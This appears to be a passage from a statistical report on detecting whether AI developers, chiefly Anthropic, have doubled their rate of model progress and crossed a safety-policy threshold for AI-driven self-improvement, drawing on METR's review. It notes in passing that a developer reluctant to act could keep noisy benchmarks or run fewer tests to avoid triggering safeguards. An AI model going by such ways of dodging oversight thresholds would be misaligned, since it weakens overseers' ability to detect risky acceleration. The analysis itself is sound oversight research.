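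Comparing a baseline of released models with a recent period that also includes experimental ones will make the recent slope too steep if the developer keeps some of its strongest models for internal use. The fairest comparison includes unreleased models from both periods, or treats the public models as a separate check. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's scores, since they cannot run the tests themselves.

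#### More frequent testing

A developer can also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. If their errors were independent, doubling the number of scores would shorten the detection time by 21%. But checkpoints from one training run share data, methods and many errors, so each additional score adds less information. If scores two months apart have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation falls by the same proportion with each month of separation, scores one month apart have a correlation of 0.71. Testing every month instead of every two months would then shorten the detection time by only about 1%.

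Checkpoints from the middle of a training run cause another problem. A model usually improves quickly during training, so early checkpoints score well below the finished model. A line through them measures how fast the model improves within one run rather than how much each finished model improves on the last. The analyst can avoid this by comparing checkpoints only at the same stage of training, such as the end of each run.

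Retesting old models is a more efficient use of extra effort. AI developers can run a 2024 model on a 2026 benchmark if they have kept a copy, whereas climate scientists cannot measure the temperature of 1975 with a modern instrument. Retesting makes the baseline more precise without any waiting, which helps most when the suspected speed-up is small. For example, a speed-up to 1.3 times the earlier rate takes 22 months to detect with a two-year baseline, but 11.5 months with an exactly known one.

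#### Lower-noise benchmarks

Halving the noise shortens the time needed to detect a speed-up by 37%, from 5.2 months to 3.3 if the rate of progress doubles and from 11.5 to 7.3 if it rises 1.3-fold. As with METR's time horizons, the way to reduce the noise is to add hard new tasks rather than repeat old ones.

A trend can be detected sooner in a noisier measure than in a quieter one if the trend there is large enough. Weatherhead and colleagues compared ultraviolet measurements from 14 American stations. If the trend were 5% a decade everywhere, it would take 16 years to detect at El Paso, where the measurements were less noisy, and 20 at Detroit. But ozone loss was greater further north, so they expected a trend of 3.2% a decade at Detroit and only 1.7% at El Paso. Detecting those trends would take 26 years at Detroit and 33 at El Paso.

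The same applies to AI benchmarks. A benchmark that most models already pass gives very stable scores, but those scores can hardly rise when capability does. A useful benchmark has little noise compared with how much its scores move in a year of ordinary progress. Analysts can measure this ratio on older models before they look for a speed-up.

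## When is the evidence strong enough to act on?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a threshold at which faster AI progress calls for stronger safeguards, but none has specified how confident it must be that the threshold has been crossed. The required confidence can matter as much as the threshold. For example, if a developer's threshold is a doubling of its rate of progress, the actual increase is 2.5-fold, and its estimate is about as precise as METR's, it will respond 92% of the time if it acts on its best estimate, but only 29% of the time if it waits until the whole 95% interval lies above 2.

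### What the thresholds require

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold twice since February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model would cross the threshold if it made two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace possible in one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate at which capabilities improve. Anthropic said it meant the rate of improvement, and made this explicit in version 3.1 in April.

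The difference matters because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain overall. A year at double that rate would bring two successive 9-fold gains, or 81-fold overall.

| Version | Progress must be twice as fast as | If the trend continues |
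|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | No condition |
| 3.1 (April) | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research | Acceleration could increase further |
| 3.4 (July) | That expected rate, and also the fastest extended rate Anthropic has observed without such contributions | Further acceleration seems likely |

Since version 3.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has also required that automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic would also cross the threshold, regardless of the rate of progress, if it had models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

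The July change fixed a flaw in the April wording. Suppose progress holds steady at 20 points a year but would have slowed to 9 without AI. The April version counts this as a doubling, even though models are improving no faster than before. In the changelog to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that it would not consider the threshold crossed in such a case. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize".

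The choice of baseline can nearly double the pace required. Epoch AI's two-segment trend line rises by 8.3 points a year before spring 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. If the earlier slope is typical of 2018–2024, twice that rate is 16.6 points a year, only slightly faster than the industry's pace by 2025. If the later slope counts as progress without significant help from AI, the July version requires 31 points a year.

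Version 3.4 defines "extended" as at least three model generations. Slopes from so few models are noisy, so the fastest one is likely to be an overestimate. With three models six months apart and noise of 2 points, the slope has a standard error of 2.8 points a year. If the true rate is always 14 points a year, the fastest of four separate three-model periods will average about 17. Noise alone then raises the threshold from 28 points a year to about 34.

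*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares this policy with those of two other developers. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement becomes Critical when a model causes a generation of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace must be sustainable for several months. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 applies when using a model has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It gives no number or duration, so a statistical test could show that progress had sped up but not that it had crossed the threshold.

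### Fixed and moving baselines

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all three companies, which is met when a model causes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. At five times the trend, three months bring 15 months of ordinary progress, 12 more than usual. Anthropic's doubling also adds 12 months of progress, but over a year.

The two thresholds match only in that total. Progress at three times the trend for a year would bring 24 extra months without reaching the proposed threshold. Anterola and colleagues deliberately set the threshold high, as a minimum standard that every company should be willing to accept.

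To apply the rule, an analyst compares a company's best model with an earlier record-setter at least three months older and divides the gain in index score by the time between them. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues read a score of 161 from Anthropic's chart, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4, which they took from two older Claude models. The calculation depends on only four scores. If each has noise of 2 points, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.6 to 4.3. That range excludes a fivefold rate but leaves open whether the rate had doubled.

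Anterola and colleagues insist on a baseline from a fixed period, because a baseline that moves forward with the data can hide steady acceleration. The table shows a hypothetical developer whose rate of progress rises by 30% every year.

| Year | Points a year | Compared with the previous year | Compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – |
| 1 | 13 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
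| 3 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

With the moving baseline, the developer's ratio would never cross a threshold of 2, however fast progress became. Averaging the previous three years instead raises the ratio only to 1.65, where it stays. With the fixed baseline, the ratio crosses the threshold in year 3.

A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because it eventually counts every old speed-up, including those due to more computing power or a new training method. Anthropic's July wording is a compromise, since its baseline rises only when progress without significant AI help sets a new record. Someone therefore has to judge when AI's help became significant. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up. If a speed-up classified that way lasts three generations, it can become the new baseline. Any AI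 contribution the company overlooked then raises the baseline for judging the next speed-up.

### Three ways to apply a threshold

A developer that plans to act once the rate of progress has doubled could do so when its best estimate of the speedup passes 2, when the lower bound of the 95% interval does, or when the upper bound does. The lower-bound rule requires strong evidence of a doubling before the developer acts, while under the upper-bound rule it acts unless there is strong evidence against a doubling.

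The next table gives the chance of acting under each rule if the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of 0.16, roughly what METR's interval implies. Acting is a false alarm if the true ratio is below 2, and failing to act is a miss if that ratio is 2 or more.

| True ratio | Upper bound passes 2 | Best estimate passes 2 | Lower bound passes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
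| 1.5 | 56% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2.5 | over 99.9% | 92% | 29% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 99% | 72% |

Each of these rules rarely mistakes an unchanged rate for a doubling. They differ most when the true ratio is between 1.5 and 3, the range in which current estimates for Anthropic fall. The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate as 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so only the upper-bound rule would trigger action. METR's wider range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3, gives the same result.

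METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. But according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. A developer following the upper-bound rule would act on that evidence, while one following its best estimate would wait. After METR's wider study in November, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

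The rules also give developers different incentives to measure progress well. If the standard error doubles, the upper-bound rule triggers action 42% of the time when the rate has not changed, so a developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards has reason to improve its data. With the same doubled error, the lower-bound rule detects a true tripling only 24% of the time, so a developer reluctant to act would benefit from running fewer tests or keeping a noisy benchmark.

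Waiting for the lower bound to exceed 2 also takes longer. The developer in the previous section has a known baseline of 14 points a year, noise of 2 points and a new model every two months. If its rate rises 2.5-fold, the best estimate has about a 90% chance of exceeding 2 after two new models, or four months. The lower bound reaches the same chance after four models, or eight months.

### Which error is worse?

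The best rule depends on what each error would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the developer has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability reaches 10%. For an analyst with no prior view of the ratio, the best-estimate rule means acting at 50%, which makes sense if the two errors are equally harmful. The lower-bound rule means acting at 97.5%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as harmful as a miss. The upper-bound rule means acting at 2.5%, which makes sense if a miss is 39 times as harmful as a false alarm.

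Reading METR's interval the same way gives a probability of a little under 40% that the true ratio is above 2. Acting would then be justified if a miss did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The main harm from a miss is lost time. In the feedback loop that Rodriguez describes, every round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build its successor. Suppose new safeguards take six months to prepare and progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. A developer that acts after four months will have the safeguards ready in month 10, after the equivalent of 25 months of progress at the old rate. One that waits eight months for the lower bound will have them ready in month 14, after the equivalent of 35 months.

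Benchmark evidence also arrives late. Anterola and colleagues note that a model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help. Zinner reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the acceleration had occurred, and later added that this had already happened.

Anthropic's policy partly allows for the delay because the company can cross the threshold by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one. On 10 November it determined that it had crossed the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on a forecast saves time but leaves outsiders less to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not published which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

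A company that delays its work because of a false alarm could lose its lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, collects Anthropic's disclosures about its own delays. The company postponed training its next large model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wrote that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably used up much of a lead of several months. The commentary questions how far the latest delay set the company back, since it kept shipping products and outsiders cannot verify the original schedule.

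Delays may also reduce safety. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument applies more strongly to a long pause than to most of what the threshold calls for. Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic's plans include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and progress reports reviewed by an outside expert. Most of this work would still be useful after a false alarm. The policy calls for delaying development only in particular cases, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

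Because some measures are much more burdensome than others, a single rule for all of them makes little sense. A developer could start keeping logs when the upper bound passes 2 and reserve a long pause for stronger evidence. Anthropic's policy mentions the similar possibility of adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that would trigger less demanding safeguards.

### What happens when analysts keep checking

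Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and in each one it must address whether it has crossed its thresholds. New models lead to further checks. Mowshowitz cites three successive estimates of Anthropic's speed-up within about six weeks: at least 1.5 times in the report on Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the report on Claude Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 from METR.

Each additional check increases the chance that noise alone will produce a significant result. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated this effect for an analyst who applies an ordinary 5% test after each equal batch of data and stops at the first significant result.

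| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Five unrelated tests would give 23%. The true figure is lower because each check reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm more when the test is for a change of slope. The newest model carries the most information about the slope, so successive results agree less. If the date of the possible change and the earlier trend are both known, five checks produce a false alarm about 18% of the time and ten checks about a quarter of the time. An analyst who also searches for the date of the change at each check has to correct for the search as well as the repeated checks.

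#### Planning the checks in advance

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate among the planned checks. With five checks, each uses a 1% threshold, so the estimate must be 2.58 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. In the two-month example, this raises the time needed to detect a doubling from 5.2 months to 5.9.

Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced for clinical trials in 1983, divides the allowed 5% false-alarm rate unevenly between checks. The analyst decides in advance how much of it to use as information accumulates. In a test for a change in slope with five planned models, the first model provides only 2% of the final information, and the first three together provide 25%. If the rate is divided in proportion to information, the first check gets less than 0.1 of the five percentage points, so an alarm requires a result at least 3.3 standard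 errors from zero. Almost half of the five points are left for the last check. This suits a slope test, in which early estimates are poor, but it makes a very early alarm unlikely.

The 95% guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds for a single check. With an always-valid method, there is a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value, so the analyst can check after each model and stop at any time, without planning the number of checks. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins developed such intervals in 1967. In a common version, they extend at least 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Detecting a doubling then takes 6.4 months or more, so unlimited checking delays detection by at least five weeks.

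#### A running total

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") chart in 1954 to detect faults in factory production. To apply it to AI progress, an analyst takes the amount by which each new model's score exceeds the old trend, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to a running total. The analyst resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when it passes a chosen level.

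The table applies this to the invented developer that releases a model every three months, using the scores from the earlier sections. The noise is 2 points, and the allowance is half of that.

| New model | Old trend | Actual score | Excess | Excess minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 119 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 118 | 123 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 121 | 129 | 8 | 7 | 14 |
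| 4 | 124 | 134 | 10 | 9 | 23 |

With an alarm level of 8, the chart raises an alarm at the third model. The effect of a single lucky score would have shrunk as later scores came in. With scores of 119, 118 and 120, for example, the total would have gone from 3 to 2 and then back to 0.

The alarm level sets the balance between speed and false alarms.

| Alarm level | First alarm in the example | Average time between false alarms |
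|---|---|---|
| 2 | Model 1, at 3 months | 11 models, or about 3 years |
| 4 | Model 2, at 6 months | 39 models, or about 10 years |
| 8 | Model 3, at 9 months | About 340 models, or 84 years |

These long gaps between false alarms depend on independent noise and an exactly known trend. If the old rate was really 3.5 points per model, not the assumed 3, the excess grows with every release. Even without noise, the total would pass 8 at the eighth model although the rate had not changed.

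A one-time jump in scores can also set off this chart's alarm, even if the rate of progress hasn't changed. A jump of 6 points puts every later score 6 points above the old trend, and the total passes the alarm level of 8 at the second model. One solution is to chart the gain from each model to the next. Doubling the rate adds 3 points to each gain, so a suitable allowance is half that, 1.5 points. After the 6-point jump, this total starts at 4.5 and falls to zero by the fourth model. An alarm level of 6 keeps the false-alarm rate over ten models to about 5% at most. But if the rate doubles, the chart has only about a 70% chance of raising an alarm by the fourth model, a year after the change.

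To use a CUSUM chart with a threshold of double the old rate, the analyst replaces the old trend with a line that rises 6 points per model. One of the same four scores is then 1 point above the line and the others are 1, 1 and 2 points below it, so the total stays at zero. A developer could run both charts, starting inexpensive safeguards when scores pull away from the old trend and adding costly ones when scores pull away from the doubled trend.

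## Did Anthropic's models start improving twice as fast in late 2025?

Anthropic's models very probably started improving faster. The best estimate is close to a doubling, but the data also fit a much smaller or larger change. The case for a speedup began in April 2026 with one unusual model, and by November it rested partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

### One unusual model

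Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model in April 2026, gave slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the breakpoint. Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and compared both models with its earlier trend, a straight line through eight earlier models ending with Claude Opus 4.6. That line rose by 13.6 points a year on the AECI. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, about five months of progress at the old rate, while Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above it.

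Noise alone is unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's result. If the eight models were evenly spaced and their scores had noise of 2 points, the score of another model released two months later would typically be about 2.5 points off the extended line. It would be off by 5.8 points or more about one time in fifty.

A single outlier is weak evidence about the new slope, however. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. The announcements were 61 days apart, so the gain is 48 points a year, about 3 times the earlier rate of 15.7 given in the Mythos card. If Mythos Preview had been finished 18 days earlier, the same gain would be 67 points a year, or 4.3 times the earlier rate.

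Opus 4.7's score suggests the jump was specific to Mythos Preview. Leaked material had described Mythos as a new tier of models, larger than Opus. If so, the larger size may have brought a one-time gain while the Opus models kept improving at their old pace. But Opus 4.7 came out so soon after Mythos Preview that Anthropic had little time to apply what it had learned from the larger model or to use it in research. Opus 4.7 also had no direct effect on the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates the ratio only from models that beat its own previous best.

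The two system cards also differ on the baseline. The Mythos card gives an earlier slope of 15.7 points a year when the break is placed at Opus 4.6, while the Opus 4.7 card gives 13.6 for the models up to Opus 4.6. A change in the benchmarks or in the set of models could explain the difference. Using the lower baseline instead of the higher one would raise a slope ratio of 1.7 to almost 2.0 without any change in the recent models.

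Anthropic's later estimates were lower than 4.28. Mowshowitz reports them as at least 1.5 and then about 1.7. Anthropic did not claim that AI caused a doubling during this period. It attributed the gains in Mythos Preview to human research, and in its public risk report in August it described the effect of AI on its research as "not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

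### What METR found

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, information on training methods and computing power, its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for future models. METR also interviewed staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

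METR published two estimates. The statistical one is a slope ratio of 1.9 on the AECI since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The other is a judgement by METR's staff, based on all the evidence they saw. Most of those who worked on the project think Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, and would not be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3.

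The range from 1.3 to 3 is not a confidence interval, since METR attached no probability to it. It is wider than the statistical interval because it allows for errors that the scores cannot reveal. METR may have underestimated the speed-up for three reasons:

- Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months.
- Anthropic is automating more of its research, which could speed up progress again.
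- AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

It may also have overestimated the speed-up:

- Research advances that did not depend on AI may have mattered more than METR assumed.
- The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers can be checked.
- Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR's statistical interval is about as wide as one would expect from a short series. Suppose METR used six models from before October 2025 and seven from after it (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and three unreleased models). With noise of 2 points and a line that bends once, a ratio of 1.9 would have an interval from 1.4 to 2.6. METR's interval is almost the same width in relative terms.

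In this example, the relative standard error is 10% for the old slope and 7% for the new one. A better estimate of the old slope would therefore help more than a few more months of new models, and Anthropic could get one by testing its older models again.

### A step at Mythos Preview or a steeper slope?

A kink model can only fit a jump as a change of slope, so the ratio of 1.9 could partly reflect the jump at Mythos Preview. The unreleased models matter here because they came out of training three to six months later. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

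The table shows how far above the old trend of 13.6 points a year each model would score under two explanations. In one, scores jumped once, by 5.8 points, with Mythos Preview. In the other, the rate of improvement rose to 1.9 times the old rate at the start of October 2025.

| Model | Date | Step only, points above old trend | Steeper slope, points above old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 | 1.8 |
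| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Model 2 | July 2026 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| Model 3 | About September 2026 | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Model 4 | About October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

The two explanations differ by only half a point for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 scored roughly on the old trend, which favours a single jump. Results from the public models alone are therefore consistent with a jump and no change in the rate of improvement, as Mowshowitz accepts.

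By October, the explanations' predictions differ by more than 6 points, three times the assumed noise. If the jump in April had been the only change, the year's progress would have equaled about 1.4 years at the old rate. METR found about two years' worth, so something else seems to have contributed.

The fitted slope ratio rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newer unreleased models, which also counts against a pure step. If the rate had returned to normal after April, adding models from the following months would have slightly reduced the ratio.

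However, mixing release dates with training dates could produce the same increase. If the true ratio were 1.7 and release came two months after training, this mismatch alone would raise the estimate to about 1.9 for the seven recent models assumed above.

A bigger weakness is that METR's interval does not exclude a step, meaning a jump followed by the old rate. A kink fitted to the step-only column of the table gives a slope ratio of about 1.5, the lower end of METR's interval, even though the underlying rate never changes. The interval is therefore good evidence against an unchanged trend with no jump, but much weaker evidence against a step.

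The direct test is to allow both a jump and a change of slope. dprkay did this on METR's chart and got a slope ratio of 1.63. If there were eight models before the jump and five from Mythos Preview onwards, with noise of 2 points, the 95% interval for that ratio would run from about 0.9 to 2.5, which includes a ratio of 1, meaning an unchanged rate.

Mowshowitz's conclusion that the unreleased models rule out a single step is therefore too strong if the recent series is this short and noisy. Those models still make a lasting speed-up more likely than a single step. Two or three more models would make it much easier to distinguish the two explanations, because the gap between their predictions grows by a point every month.

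### Does the result depend on October 2025?

METR's breakpoint almost coincides with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. Anthropic's April card gave a slope ratio of 2.00 for a break at that model, so half a year of new models has barely changed the estimate for a break around that date. This is reassuring, but a jump in the middle of the period could also have kept the fitted ratio nearly constant for the first year.

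The evidence for some increase would hold up even if the date of the change had been chosen to fit the data best. On a logarithmic scale, METR's estimate is about four standard errors from a ratio of 1, which gives a Wald statistic of about 16. That exceeds both the threshold of 6.4 for a kink from Davies's method and the stricter threshold of 8.68 from Andrews's table.

Correlated errors would weaken the result more. If METR calculated its interval as if the models' errors were independent, and the true standard error is 1.7 times as large, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to 1.1–3.2, which still excludes 1. But the Wald statistic falls to 5.6, which is significant if the date of the change was fixed in advance but not quite if it was found by searching.

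There is some support from outside Anthropic. Using only released models, nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's models also began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025 on the public ECI. Epoch AI calculates that index, so the speed-up does not depend only on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. The evidence is not fully independent, because many of the models are the same. nostalgebraist also notes that the public data are sparse and noisy.

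#### Was Anthropic unusually slow before?

Part of the ratio may come from Anthropic's slow earlier pace. According to nostalgebraist, the industry-wide speed-up of 2024 was a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models took over the frontier. Anthropic's progress did not speed up that year. It sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. Each company sped up once, so the frontier's pace has not doubled twice.

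The industry's slope after spring 2024 was 1.85 times its earlier slope. If Anthropic's slope had risen by the same factor in 2024, the ratio of its recent slope to that higher baseline would be about 1.03 instead of 1.9. Anthropic may therefore have caught up with a change that had already happened elsewhere. In that case, its models would still be improving about twice as fast as before, but the 1.9 ratio would be a poor measure of how far Anthropic had exceeded the pace that current methods normally allow.

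Smaller differences in the baseline also change the ratio. Multiplying the Opus 4.7 card's baseline of 13.6 points a year by a ratio of 1.9 gives a recent rate of 25.8 points a year. Dividing that rate by the earlier slopes in the Mythos card, which range from 14.8 to 15.7, gives ratios between 1.6 and 1.7.

Descriptions of METR's result also use different baseline periods. METR's staff compare the current rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* quotes METR as finding that the past year's benchmark progress matched that of October 2023 to October 2025. Cotra uses the twelve months before October 2025 as the baseline. These descriptions agree if Anthropic's earlier progress was steady, but otherwise each baseline would give a different ratio.

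A fair baseline would have to be 90% higher than the one METR measured for the best estimate to fall to 1, meaning no speed-up, and 50% higher for the lower end of the interval to reach 1. The differences between Anthropic's own cards are much smaller than either figure. Only a comparison with what other developers had already achieved comes close to removing the speed-up.

### What the redactions hide

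Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought they were right.

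METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A reader who could see all of it might therefore reach a different conclusion from METR's.

The redactions probably weaken the estimate of the rate less than the explanation for it. The AECI result is public, and the staff's judgement of about 2 is close to it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Cotra reports that it redacted the reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up.

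The staff's judgement suggests that the hidden evidence supported a high ratio. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Mowshowitz adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Suppose an analyst initially thought the ratio was most likely about 1.2, with a one-in-six chance that it exceeded 1.5. Combining this prior with METR's interval using Bayes' rule gives an estimate of about 1.6. If METR's staff began with similar doubts, the AECI scores alone should not have raised their estimate to 2. Either they gave their earlier doubts little weight or the rest of the evidence raised their estimate. Mowshowitz prefers the second explanation and treats the published scores as the part of a stronger case that METR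 was allowed to show.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the rate of progress doubles and AI automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Between August and November, Anthropic, METR and outside commentators took different positions on whether the company had reached it.

#### The August risk report

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and Anthropic considered it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that it was "plausible" that the company exceeded a factor of 2 overall. METR calculated from the figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading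 indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", and the statistics support this. To show that a ratio of 1.97 is below 2, Anthropic would need an interval about twenty times narrower than METR's. Anthropic could not determine from the data whether the ratio was above or below 2, so the public wording sounded more certain than the evidence allowed.

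In its review of the risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Unlike Anthropic, it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. According to KSL, METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used AI models, and METR thought the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing made the results weak evidence about risk.

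#### The filing and the dispute in November

In early November, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its stock-market listing, warning investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted by Cotra). The warning concerned future models. Anthropic had not identified any current model as over the threshold and was still assessing the data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

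Cotra disagreed on 6 November, the day after METR published its findings. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. METR had found that Anthropic's progress had been about twice as fast for a year, and it thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra thought these findings already met both conditions in the policy.

Her conclusion requires treating 1.9 as about 2, which is reasonable given the width of the interval. The baseline is a more serious problem, because the policy compares progress with the fastest extended rate before AI contributed significantly, whereas METR's ratio uses an ordinary trend over the whole earlier period. If the baseline were 20% higher, as in the earlier example with noisy scores, METR's estimate would fall to about 1.6.

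Other evidence supports Cotra. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and a slope fitted to the whole year would understate the latest rate if progress were still speeding up. An expected doubling also counts under the policy.

The positions also refer to different models and periods. METR's review concerned the models of July, the filing distinguished between current and future models, and Cotra considered the company's overall progress up to October. The models could have crossed the threshold between July and October.

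#### What each rule would have recommended

The choice of rule matters more than these differences in wording. With METR's estimate, only the upper-bound rule would have triggered action, though the best-estimate rule came close.

Weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm is more useful than asking whether the estimate is above 2. The table shows the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 for three estimates, assuming each is as precise as METR's and the analyst had no earlier view. The last column shows how many times as harmful as a false alarm a miss would have to be to justify acting.

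| Estimate | Chance that the ratio exceeds 2 | Harm of a miss needed to justify acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7, from the Haiku 5.5 card | 15% | 5.5 times a false alarm |
| 1.9, from METR's study | 37% | 1.7 times |
| 1.97, from the private August data | 46% | 1.2 times |

A developer that considers a miss ten times as harmful as a false alarm should act on any of the three estimates, while one that considers them equally harmful should wait in every case. Whether the figure was 1.7 or 1.97 changes the decision only for a developer whose weighting falls between these two.

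Even the estimate of 1.7 would probably have justified inexpensive safeguards. But much of the measured change may have been a jump at Mythos Preview, which is a good reason to wait for more models before starting a long pause.

Anthropic's determination on 10 November, five days after METR's report, ended the dispute over whether the policy's safeguards should now apply, but not over whether the July models had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that the company would release its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. To resolve the statistical questions, that analysis would need to include the scores and training dates of models from before and after October 2025.

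## How much of a speed-up is due to AI doing the research?

AI's contribution to a speed-up is the difference between the actual rate of progress and the rate the developer would have reached with the same computing power, staff and data but without AI help. Nobody can observe the second rate. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up, but most of its evidence is secret. Public figures for AI's effect on individual programmers and researchers range from a slowdown, in a trial from early 2025, to a twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported in October 2026.

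Holding computing power fixed matters because the chips that run AI assistants could otherwise run experiments. AI help speeds up research only if it is worth more than the experiments it displaces. The 80% covers only what AI has added since METR's baseline period, from March 2024 to October 2025, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI tools during that period.

### Why a trend cannot identify the cause

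A slope ratio of 1.9 would look the same whether AI, a new training method or a larger staff had caused it. The 2024 speed-up was about as large, and Popst argues that it came too early for AI help to explain it. The cause of the jump at Claude Mythos Preview is also unclear. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that Anthropic credits human efforts for the jump but won't share the details.

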